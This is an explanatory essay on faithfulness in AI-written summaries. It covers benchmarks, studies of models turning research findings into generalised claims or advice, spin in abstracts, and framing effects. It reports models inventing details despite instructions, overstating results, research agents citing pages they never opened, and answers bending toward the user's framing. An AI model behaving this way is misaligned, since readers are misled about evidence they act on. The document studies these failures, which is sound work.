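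Liu and colleagues also asked the same five models to write an abstract of their own unpublished paper, telling them not to go beyond what it explicitly stated. They found eight errors in the five abstracts, one or two in each. Claude reported that the study had measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, a very common statistic, when it had used Krippendorff's alpha. The paper describes a similarity in style across all the models, and Kimi added that it was strongest between GPT and Claude, which has no basis in the text. This is only one document, but it suggests that models in 2026 still filled in likely details, even when explicitly told not to.

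### When the addition is sound and useful

Suppose a summary of the back-pain trial ends with the sentence "The trial was too short to show whether the relief lasts." The report doesn't include this conclusion, but it gives the trial's length, and anyone who knows that back pain can last for years would draw it. Patients also need to know it. Researchers disagree about whether a faithful summary may include such an inference.

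On the strict view, a summary should contain only what the source supports. The software company Vectara, which ranks models by hallucination rate, instructs each model to use only the information in the passage, adding "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Such a rule exists because if the summariser mixes in other knowledge, however good, readers can't tell which parts they could cite or which would still hold if the source turned out to be wrong.

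Maynez and colleagues took a permissive view in 2020. They wrote that the field had no consensus, but argued that hallucinations "are acceptable if they lead to better summaries" and those summaries are factual given the document and background knowledge, because good human summarisers add information that isn't in the source all the time. A sports report is better if the writer understands the game, and a summary for beginners has to explain terms that the source takes for granted.

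Liu and colleagues built a version of this view into their scoring. Their annotators were to check each claim against the source first. They could then use credible outside references to check widely accepted general knowledge that the source presupposes. A summary could earn the top mark for faithfulness if the source or such references supported every claim. Human writers beat all five models on faithfulness under this looser rule, which is closer to factual accuracy than to strict faithfulness.

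Whether checkers may look beyond the source can change whether human or model summaries score higher. In their main automatic test, Liu and colleagues let the checkers use both the source and the web, and human summaries scored higher than the models'. When they switched off the web, the human summaries still led on four of the five collections, by about 0.06. The models led on SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles about them for general readers. The human writers scored 0.69 there, and the five models scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Liu and colleagues conclude that the source-only test penalises science writers for legitimate background. They add that people tend to include outside material deliberately, as context, while models more often fabricate it. The human score recovered when the checkers could use the web again, which suggests that much of what the writers had added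 was true. It is weaker evidence of why they added it, and writing a news story about a paper is a different job from summarising it.

A middle course is to label true additions separately. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithBench, a set of human-annotated summaries that uses the label "benign" for information that world knowledge supports but the article does not contain. "Unwanted" covers contradictions and unsupported content, and "questionable" covers unclear cases. Version B would count as benign under this scheme if the drug does reduce inflammation.

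Version B is not benign if the reader is deciding whether to take the drug, because the explanation makes the trial's result more convincing. If a second summary gives the same explanation, it will look like independent confirmation, even though both models may have taken it from the same textbooks. By contrast, adding "2016" to a story about the London mayoral race doesn't give anyone a reason to act.

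For summaries that people act on, requiring additions to be true is too weak a test, and banning all inference is too broad. The conditions for unnoticed advice are a better guide because they depend on whether an addition favours some action and whether it is marked as an addition. A summariser can often meet both standards by rewording. "The report gives no results after 12 weeks" describes the source and lets the patient draw the conclusion about lasting relief. Where rewording isn't possible, a few words such as "other research suggests" would be enough to mark the addition, although labelling every definition and date this way would make a summary tiresome to read.

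### Current benchmark scores

Two large benchmarks measure how often models stay within a supplied text. FACTS Grounding, from Google, gives a model a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. According to *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, a filter first disqualifies responses that don't address the request, so that a model can't win with an empty answer. Three AI judges then each decide, yes or no, whether the document supports the response. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) gives results for 15 models from a revised version with better judges.

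Vectara's ranking covers only summaries. Its current version uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance, and limits each summary to a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's own detection model gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The results below date from around the release of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025.

| Model | FACTS Grounding: responses that passed | Vectara: summaries flagged |
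|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | – |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | over 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 3.3% |

Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the ranking is of little use now. The results are more useful for showing how much failure rates vary between tests. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of the FACTS tasks but on fewer than 14% of Vectara's articles. FACTS includes tasks other than summaries, and a response can fail without inventing anything if it doesn't answer the request. A model's "hallucination rate" therefore means little without the name of the test.

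Newer and stronger models were not reliably more faithful. On FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5. On Vectara's test, the small Flash-Lite model beat every well-known reasoning model. This may be because models that reason more also add more conclusions of their own, but that is a guess, since neither benchmark separates inferences from other errors.

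Both publishers have a stake in the results. Google's models took three of the top four places on Google's grounding test, and Vectara sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Both also depend on automatic judges, which can be unreliable. FaithBench contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles, written by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The articles were chosen because existing detectors disagreed on them most. A small AI judge prompted for the task reached a balanced accuracy of 72%. Because the cases are deliberately difficult, error rates from FaithBench don't represent summaries in general.

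### Errors in hospital discharge summaries

Doctors write a discharge summary when a patient leaves hospital, and whoever treats the patient next relies on it. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, compared summaries written by physicians with those written by a large language model for 100 randomly chosen hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Each summary received two reviews from a pool of 22 senior physicians, who did not know who or what had written it. The reviewers counted inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, and rated the potential harm of every error from 0 to 7.

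The model's summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the physicians' summaries. Individual errors were about equally harmful, with average harm scores of 1.35 for the model's and 1.34 for the physicians'. Only six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. Because the model made more errors, its summaries as a whole had a higher average harm score than the physicians' (0.84 against 0.36), though both scores are low.

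Physicians also make a fair number of mistakes, which you would not see from a hallucination rate for the model alone. The reviewers rated overall quality almost the same, 3.67 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians on a scale from 1 to 5, and had no clear preference between them. They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent, but less comprehensive. The model's 60% more errors therefore made no detectable difference to the overall judgement, even among experts who were looking for errors. The researchers analysed the data in July 2024, and a current model might well do better. They concluded that hospitals could use such drafts after a human review.

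### What a low hallucination rate leaves unmeasured

Unlike the discharge study, most faithfulness benchmarks don't count omissions as errors. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scored summaries of 150 English documents for faithfulness and completeness, the share of a document's key facts that the summary contains. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86% to 89% on faithfulness but only 50% to 55% on completeness. Short summaries have to leave things out, so 100% completeness would be an unreasonable target. But two summaries could each keep half of the key facts, one with a drug's benefits and the other with its risks, and get identical scores on both measures.

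Completeness also depends on who decides which facts are key. Min and colleagues chose categories for each type of document, and a language model then extracted the facts that fitted them. For medical papers, the categories were research findings, descriptions of disease, experiments, treatment and prevention. Side effects have no separate category, though they could fall under findings or treatment. If they didn't, omitting them would not lower the completeness score of version E of the back-pain summary.

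A percentage makes even judgements of faithfulness look more reliable than they are. Min and colleagues' annotators agreed at 0.58 about whether sentences were faithful, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Of the six types of document, medical papers had the lowest agreement, at 0.46. This was despite the annotators having AI-written arguments for and against each sentence to help them.

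Benchmark prompts also differ from the ones people ordinarily use. Vectara's rate measures how often models add something after being told not to infer, an instruction few people give when they paste in a contract or a test result. Liu and colleagues compared prompts on 120 documents. Human summaries beat the models' on faithfulness 68% of the time when the prompt gave detailed instructions, and 74% when it was a single sentence asking for a summary. When each model checked its draft against the source and revised it, the figure was 64%. These differences are small, come from a small sample and rely on the looser definition of faithfulness, but they suggest that a published hallucination rate may understate how often ordinary users get unfaithful summaries.

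## Research findings restated as recommendations

Faithfulness checkers can miss claims that are broader than the source supports. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such claims directly in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They also counted the summaries that turned a finding into a recommendation.

Their main material was 200 abstracts, the short summaries that researchers write for their own papers. Half came from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from four journals that cover several sciences, including *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles. Experts had already summarised these articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians, which allowed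 a comparison with human writers.

Two coders looked for three kinds of shift between a source and its summary. A generic claim is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".

| Shift | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified to generic | After hip or knee replacement, more patients on aspirin than on enoxaparin had a blood clot within 90 days | "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots (LLaMA 3.3) |
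| Past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Descriptive to action-guiding | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in heart patients | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A text counted as "generalised" if it contained at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding conclusion, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who didn't know where the summaries came from, recoded 100 of the texts. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. That is well above the 0.58 for faithfulness in Min and colleagues' study, probably because people can agree on the tense of a verb more easily than on whether a source supports a sentence.

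### How often the models generalised

All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts, so these abstracts allow the fairest comparison. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Texts with a generalised conclusion, out of 100 | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The abstracts themselves | 20 | – |
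| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are the numbers in the table minus the 20 abstracts that already generalised. LLaMA 3.3 had the highest rate, broadening the conclusions of 73 of the 80 abstracts that contained no generalised conclusion.

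Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts did. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not, but that doesn't prove they matched the source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 summaries, twice the 20 abstracts that did, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5 generalised in 41, and the difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.047) but would have missed the paper's stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis.

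Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, and the LLaMA and Claude models fit that trend. But with the simple prompt, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 generalised less often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so the trend depends a good deal on which models and prompts one compares.

The expert summaries of the full articles did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. The models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4.85 means fewer than five times as many generalised summaries. On the medical abstracts, for example, LLaMA 3.3 raised the number of generalised texts from 20 to 89 out of 100, about four and a half times as many, while the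 odds rose 32-fold, from 20/80 to 89/11. The 4.85 figure also averages over very different models, from about twice the experts' odds for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 times for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model.

Across the abstract summaries, asking the models for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Telling them to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they haven't tested this. Summary length could also explain the result. One present-tense conclusion is enough to classify a text as generalised, so if the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries, it also gave the models more chances to write one. Claude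 3.5 Sonnet, however, generalised less often with this prompt.

Temperature made a larger difference. This setting affects how often a system picks a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Only 400 of the summaries used the lower setting, and many chat websites don't let users change the temperature.

### How often description became recommendation

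For the four older models, the paper breaks down the shifts by type across all 200 abstracts with the simple prompt.

| Model | Recommendation added | Recommendation lost | Generic claim added | Generic claim lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 4 | 31 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 5 | 10 | 53 | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 12 |

In 800 summaries, the models added a recommendation 19 times and lost one 30 times. Explicit shifts into advice were therefore rare, and no more common than the reverse. The models added generic claims more often than they lost them, with 148 additions and 62 losses. The accuracy prompt may have made added recommendations more likely than lost ones. With it, the two GPT models added 17 recommendations and lost 13 in 400 summaries, compared with 8 and 11 under the simple prompt, but these numbers are too small to support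 a firm conclusion.

The coders recorded only whether a text contained a recommendation, so this method misses summaries that make an existing recommendation stronger. It is also not always clear what counts as a recommendation. One of the paper's examples of an added recommendation is DeepSeek's description of a surgical procedure as "a safe and effective treatment option", which contains no "should". The abstract reported that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully".

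For the six newer models, the paper gives only totals. Peters and Chin-Yee have posted their coded conclusions online, so other researchers could produce the missing count. Until someone publishes it, the finding that open recommendations are rare applies only to models already in use at the start of 2024.

Oddly, for every older model and every prompt, the number of summaries that became generalised is the same as the number that moved from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, both numbers are 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41 for GPT-4 Turbo, 43 for LLaMA 2 and 10 for Claude 2.

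The definitions probably explain this. Generic claims are defined as present tense, and coders would normally treat a recommendation such as "should be considered" as present tense too. Any text with a generic or action-guiding conclusion then also has a present-tense one, so those two categories can't add to the total. Generic shifts can still outnumber the total, as they do for GPT-3.5 Turbo (31 against 23), because when an abstract already has a present-tense conclusion, its summary can add a generic claim without changing class. If this reading is right, the percentages and odds ratios for all ten models depend only on whether a summary states a result in the present tense when its source does not.

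### How a widened claim supports an action

Version C of the back-pain summary is "The drug relieves chronic back pain." A patient who wants that relief can conclude from this sentence that they should take the drug, even though the sentence doesn't tell anyone to take it.

The trial report supports only a weaker conclusion, because only ten more people in every hundred got relief with the drug than with the placebo. A patient who reads this still has to ask whether they resemble the people in the trial, and whether the extra chance of relief is worth the risk of side effects. Version C leaves out the figures that would prompt those questions, so it meets the three conditions for unnoticed advice if the patient asked only for a summary.

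Generic claims are also hard to contradict. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example "children like sweets", which may mean some, most or all children. Similarly, someone could defend version C even though more than half of the people on the drug reported no reduction in pain. Experiments can test how readers interpret such claims.

In a real example from the paper, one abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar in this group, leaving out the dose, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of any effect on body mass index. A family choosing between this drug and one that also reduces weight could miss that last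 finding, even if it mattered most to them.

### Is the present tense a mistake?

Changing a finding from the past tense to the present is often ordinary English. People say that aspirin reduces fever, not that it reduced fever in certain trials, and scientists write this way too. Of the 100 abstracts from journals that cover several sciences, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. Leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense for results. Some of the models' apparent overgeneralising may therefore come from writing about medicine in the style of the other sciences.

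In a critical essay, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch goes further and argues that summaries are supposed to generalise to some extent. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, whereas authors use the discussion section to interpret their results and extend them well beyond the data. Readers expect some of that from a summary. On this view, the study's method detects departures from the wording of abstracts but can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

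Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified and useful, since the public wants to know what a result means now. But they argue that when a user has asked only for a summary, it should be judged against the source. The source's researchers may have kept their wording narrow on purpose, because the evidence didn't support anything broader.

The reply is sound as a point about faithfulness. The expert summaries partly support it, because their writers informed doctors without generalising significantly more than the articles did, although a digest from a medical journal's publisher may use the past tense only because the journal does. But the reply doesn't show that every shift matters to someone making a decision. Changing "did not result in" to "does not" hardly affects anyone's reasons for drinking coffee, whereas calling a drug effective and safe, without giving its dose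 or the length of the trial, can affect whether someone takes it.

A measure based on tense can also miss widened claims. "The drug relieved chronic back pain" would probably count as restricted, though, like version C, it omits the placebo group and the 12 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make their systems report scientific results in the past tense. This would immediately improve a model's score on their test but would hardly inform the patient with back pain any better.

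### Advice in university press releases

People also broaden findings, including this one. Utrecht University announced the study in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* and wrote that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study compared the breadth of claims but did not test whether the broader ones were false.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they announced. It graded advice on four levels: none, implicit, explicit but not addressed to the public, and explicit advice to the reader. One of its examples of implicit advice is that exercising with a best friend "increases the chance of a child keeping fit and active". Like version C, the statement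 contains no instruction.

Sumner and colleagues found that 85 of 462 press releases (18%) gave stronger advice than the paper. By comparison, the four older models added a recommendation to 1.5% to 3% of summaries. Sumner and colleagues report their figure as 40% because they count only the 213 cases in which the paper, the press release or the news coverage contained any advice.

The difference in method accounts for some of that gap. Sumner and colleagues counted implicit advice and any step up their scale, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee counted only recommendations where the source had none. Press officers also try to attract attention, unlike summarisers. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to think that these models invented advice more often than university press offices did.

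News stories were also more likely to contain exaggerated advice when the press release did (58%, compared with 17% when it did not). Someone who asks a chat assistant to summarise a health story may therefore get an accurate summary of advice that the researchers never gave.

The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news stories is less certain than it first looked. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study, under the same title, with press releases from 2014 and 2015. They dropped the "implicit" level and found exaggerated advice in 51% of 74 cases, but news stories were no more likely to exaggerate when the press release had done so. They also came to doubt their definition of exaggerated advice. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a warning not to overindulge, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated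 advice. Such a warning makes the finding less persuasive, but readers would still want to know that it didn't come from the study.

Measuring overstatement may help reduce it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* compared press releases about correlational research from before and after Sumner and colleagues published their study of health news. The share that overstated cause and effect fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, though the researchers warn that other factors or chance could explain the drop.

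### When the abstract already favours the treatment

Judging a summary against its source has a drawback, because the source can be slanted too. Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of trials with no statistically significant effect on their main outcome. The survey found spin in about 60% of the abstracts.

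Yun and colleagues tested 22 language models on 30 such abstracts from cancer trials, each paired with a version that researchers had rewritten for an earlier study to remove the spin. In one pair, the researchers had changed the conclusion that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B" to say that it was "not more effective". For each abstract, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun versions than for the neutral ones. In the earlier study, human experts' ratings were 0.71 points higher for the spun versions.

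The models also summarised both versions in language simple enough for a ten-year-old. Three models then rated these summaries, and the gap between the spun and neutral versions was 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points, depending on the model. These gaps are close to those for the original abstracts, so simplifying the text did not remove the spin. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models had amplified it, and no human readers rated the summaries.

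Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. On average they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. When Yun and colleagues had the models check for spin before rating the treatment, the average gap fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. On a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions, the gap was smaller to begin with, at 1.99 points, and checking first helped less. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

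A summary that repeats an abstract's spin is faithful to the abstract and adds no judgement, but it still gives the patient a stronger case for the treatment than the trial supports. To avoid repeating the spin, a summariser has to compare the abstract's conclusion with the reported figures, which is more than most people mean when they ask for a summary.

### Evidence from 2026 models

No one appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on the models of 2026. Grawitch tried their three prompts on their own paper with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grawitch did not reliably see the same shifts, but describes this result as anecdotal.

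The nearest larger study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, concerns research reports that draw on many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for exceptions and counter-evidence. An AI judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing.

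Across four sets of questions, about a quarter of Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% of Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini's. The Claude models had been the most restrained in 2025, on a different task, but they were not here. The judge may be too severe. In a sample of 73 conclusions, a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of those the judge had scored that high.

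Singha Roy and colleagues describe a recurring pattern they call scope expansion, in which a system reports a result from a particular setting without its limits. Systems also did more smoothing when asked which of two approaches was more promising, apparently because they dropped qualifications to justify a choice. Users who ask such questions know they are getting a recommendation, but may not realise how much contrary evidence the system has left out.

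The systems often cited pages they hadn't opened, relying on search results instead. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructions to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents and the instructions each had a much smaller effect alone, but unlike the accuracy prompt in 2025, the instructions did not backfire.

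The first report on how an AI system can keep learning without losing what it already knows advised in its conclusion that protection for older knowledge "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The documents it cited contained evidence that freezing works too. When the model rewrote the conclusion using those documents and the new instructions, it still recommended protecting older knowledge, but listed freezing among the ways to do it.

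## How a true wording can recommend

In version D of the back-pain summary, "45% improved" and "55% got no relief" describe the same result but could lead a patient to opposite decisions. Psychologists long treated deciding differently because of the wording as a mistake. Some now argue that it can be sensible, because people's choice of wording reveals something about what they think. Whether an AI system's choice of wording is informative in the same way is much less clear.

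### Equivalent wordings and selective emphasis

Researchers use "framing" in two senses. The narrower one, equivalence framing, is a choice between descriptions where, if one is true, the other must be too. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

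| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will (78%) |

The certain option leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead under either wording, and the gamble is also the same. Changing the wording moved support for the certain option by 50 percentage points.

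Version D is a simpler case, because it describes one treatment with one figure. Psychologists call this attribute framing. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie review experiments in which people were more likely to accept a treatment with an 80% survival rate after five years than one with a 20% mortality rate. People also prefer ground beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat".

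The broader sense is emphasis framing. The web page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 definition. Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." in order to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do about it. He called the last of these a "treatment recommendation", where the treatment can be a remedy for any kind of problem. Version E, which leaves out the side effects, is a medical case of emphasis framing.

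Tversky and Kahneman used "frame" to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the options, one of several definitions compared in *Implications of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001). A summary's wording can affect a decision only if it changes that conception.

Readers look irrational when equivalent wordings lead them to different decisions, because they have the same facts either way. Their response to emphasis is unsurprising, since a text that omits the side effects changes what they know.

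### What a choice of wording gives away

In 2003 McKenzie and Nelson offered another explanation, which Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, developed. Their argument has four steps:

1. Speakers do not choose between equivalent wordings at random. The choice varies with what they know and think about the thing they are describing.
2. Listeners are sensitive to this pattern, often without realising it.
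3. A speaker's choice of wording is therefore evidence of what the speaker knows or thinks.
4. A listener who decides differently after a different wording may be using that evidence, and need not be irrational.

The third step depends on the difference between a statement and the fact that someone chose to make it. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are logically equivalent, but a listener also learns which description the speaker chose, so "she said it was half full" and "she said it was half empty" are not equivalent. Sher and McKenzie therefore replace logical equivalence with what they call information equivalence, which holds only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between two wordings. An inference from that choice is like an implicature, except that the speaker need not intend it.

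Experiments support the first step. McKenzie and Nelson found that people were more likely to call a cup half empty if it had started full. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted some of them to land on the rarer colour. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of participants reported the number of black results if black was the rarer colour on the die, compared with 36% if it was the more common one. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected. Psychologists call the expected level a reference point.

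These figures also show how much a listener could learn. Suppose a listener knows that the result was three of each, but doesn't know which die the speaker rolled and considers the two types equally likely. If the speaker reports the black total, the probability that black was the rarer colour is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70.

If the speaker reports the white total, it is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. More generally, if A is a wording and C is some fact about the thing described,

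odds of C after hearing A = odds of C before × P(A | C) / P(A | not C).

The wording is evidence for C whenever the last fraction is above 1. Here it is about 2.3.

To test the second step, Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Participants were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. Questionnaires showed that they hadn't realised the experiment was about how they interpreted the words.

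Wording can also reflect an opinion. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless. The brilliant team took on harder projects, so both teams had the same success rate. Participants describing the team to a supervisor were much more likely to give the success rate, rather than the failure rate, if the team was brilliant. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation. Either rate gives the supervisor the same information, but the choice of "success" or "failure" hints at whether to keep funding the team.

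This evidence doesn't prove that such inferences cause framing effects. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested that directly in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, with 414 students who imagined recruiting a basketball player. Students who read that the player "made 40%" of his shots rated his value at 4.93 out of 10 on average, while those who read that he "missed 60%" rated it at 3.42. A separate set of students read one of the two wordings and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" estimated on average that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, compared with 49% among those who read "missed".

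The researchers then passed each estimate to a new student. Every new student also read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, so only the estimate could differ. Their ratings averaged 5.50 when the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed". The estimates alone produced a gap of about one point, compared with a point and a half for the wordings themselves. The text also called the player's performance "quite unusual", which may have widened both gaps.

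If readers use wording to guess what is typical, people who already know what is typical should respond to it less. In a second experiment with 364 people, Leong and colleagues described the free throws of a candidate for a professional team and gave participants a basketball quiz. The predicted gap in ratings between the two wordings was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong and 0.56 for those who got them all right. For a medical treatment described by survival or by deaths, the gap stayed at about 2.4 points regardless of basketball knowledge. In an unplanned analysis, the basketball gap shrank with knowledge only among women, while men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

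Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the older explanation, that "lean" has nicer associations than "fat". Leong and colleagues' results are hard to explain that way, though associations may still contribute. Even if the inference account is right, it justifies only the direction of a reader's response. A patient who infers from "45% improved" that the speaker probably thinks well of the drug has a reason to favour it, but may still favour it too strongly.

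The argument is also weaker for the disease problem that made framing famous. In a preliminary experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most participants described the gamble by both its good and its bad outcome, whereas each of Tversky and Kahneman's versions used only lives saved or only deaths. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether leaked information explains the original result.

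### When the speaker is a language model

If a pharmacist friend tells a patient that "45% improved", the patient can reasonably infer that the friend considers this a good result for back pain. "55% got no relief" would suggest that the friend was disappointed. A chat assistant's wording supports this kind of inference only if the assistant would have chosen different words for a drug that had the same percentage but compared badly with other treatments. If it would write "45% improved" in either case, the fraction in the formula is 1 and the wording is no evidence about the drug.

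A model's choice of words may reflect something other than its judgement of the subject, for several reasons. One is a general tendency to be positive. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, cites earlier research that found model-written text more positive in tone than human text. If a model prefers positive wording whatever the subject, using it is not evidence that the model judged a particular subject favourably.

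A summary's slant can also come from the wording of its source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the source's framing in only about 15% of summaries. In the rest, any opinion the wording may reveal is that of whoever wrote the source. A patient who takes "45% improved" as the assistant's independent view may be reading wording chosen by the researchers who tested the drug.

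The wording of a user's question can also affect the answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same trial abstracts with positive or negative versions of a question, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" An AI judge recorded which way each answer said the evidence pointed. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. The gap grew from 3 points for single questions to nearly 8 in conversations where the user kept pressing one view. The effects are modest, and some of the pairs, such as "safe" and "dangerous", are not exact opposites. The study also measured the answers' conclusions, not their choice of words. Still, if a negative question can change what a model concludes from a trial, it can probably also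 change whether the model reports successes or failures.

Training may encourage this. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models, which score outputs during training, were more sensitive to differences among positive words when the prompt was positive, and among negative words when it was negative. People show a similar pattern.

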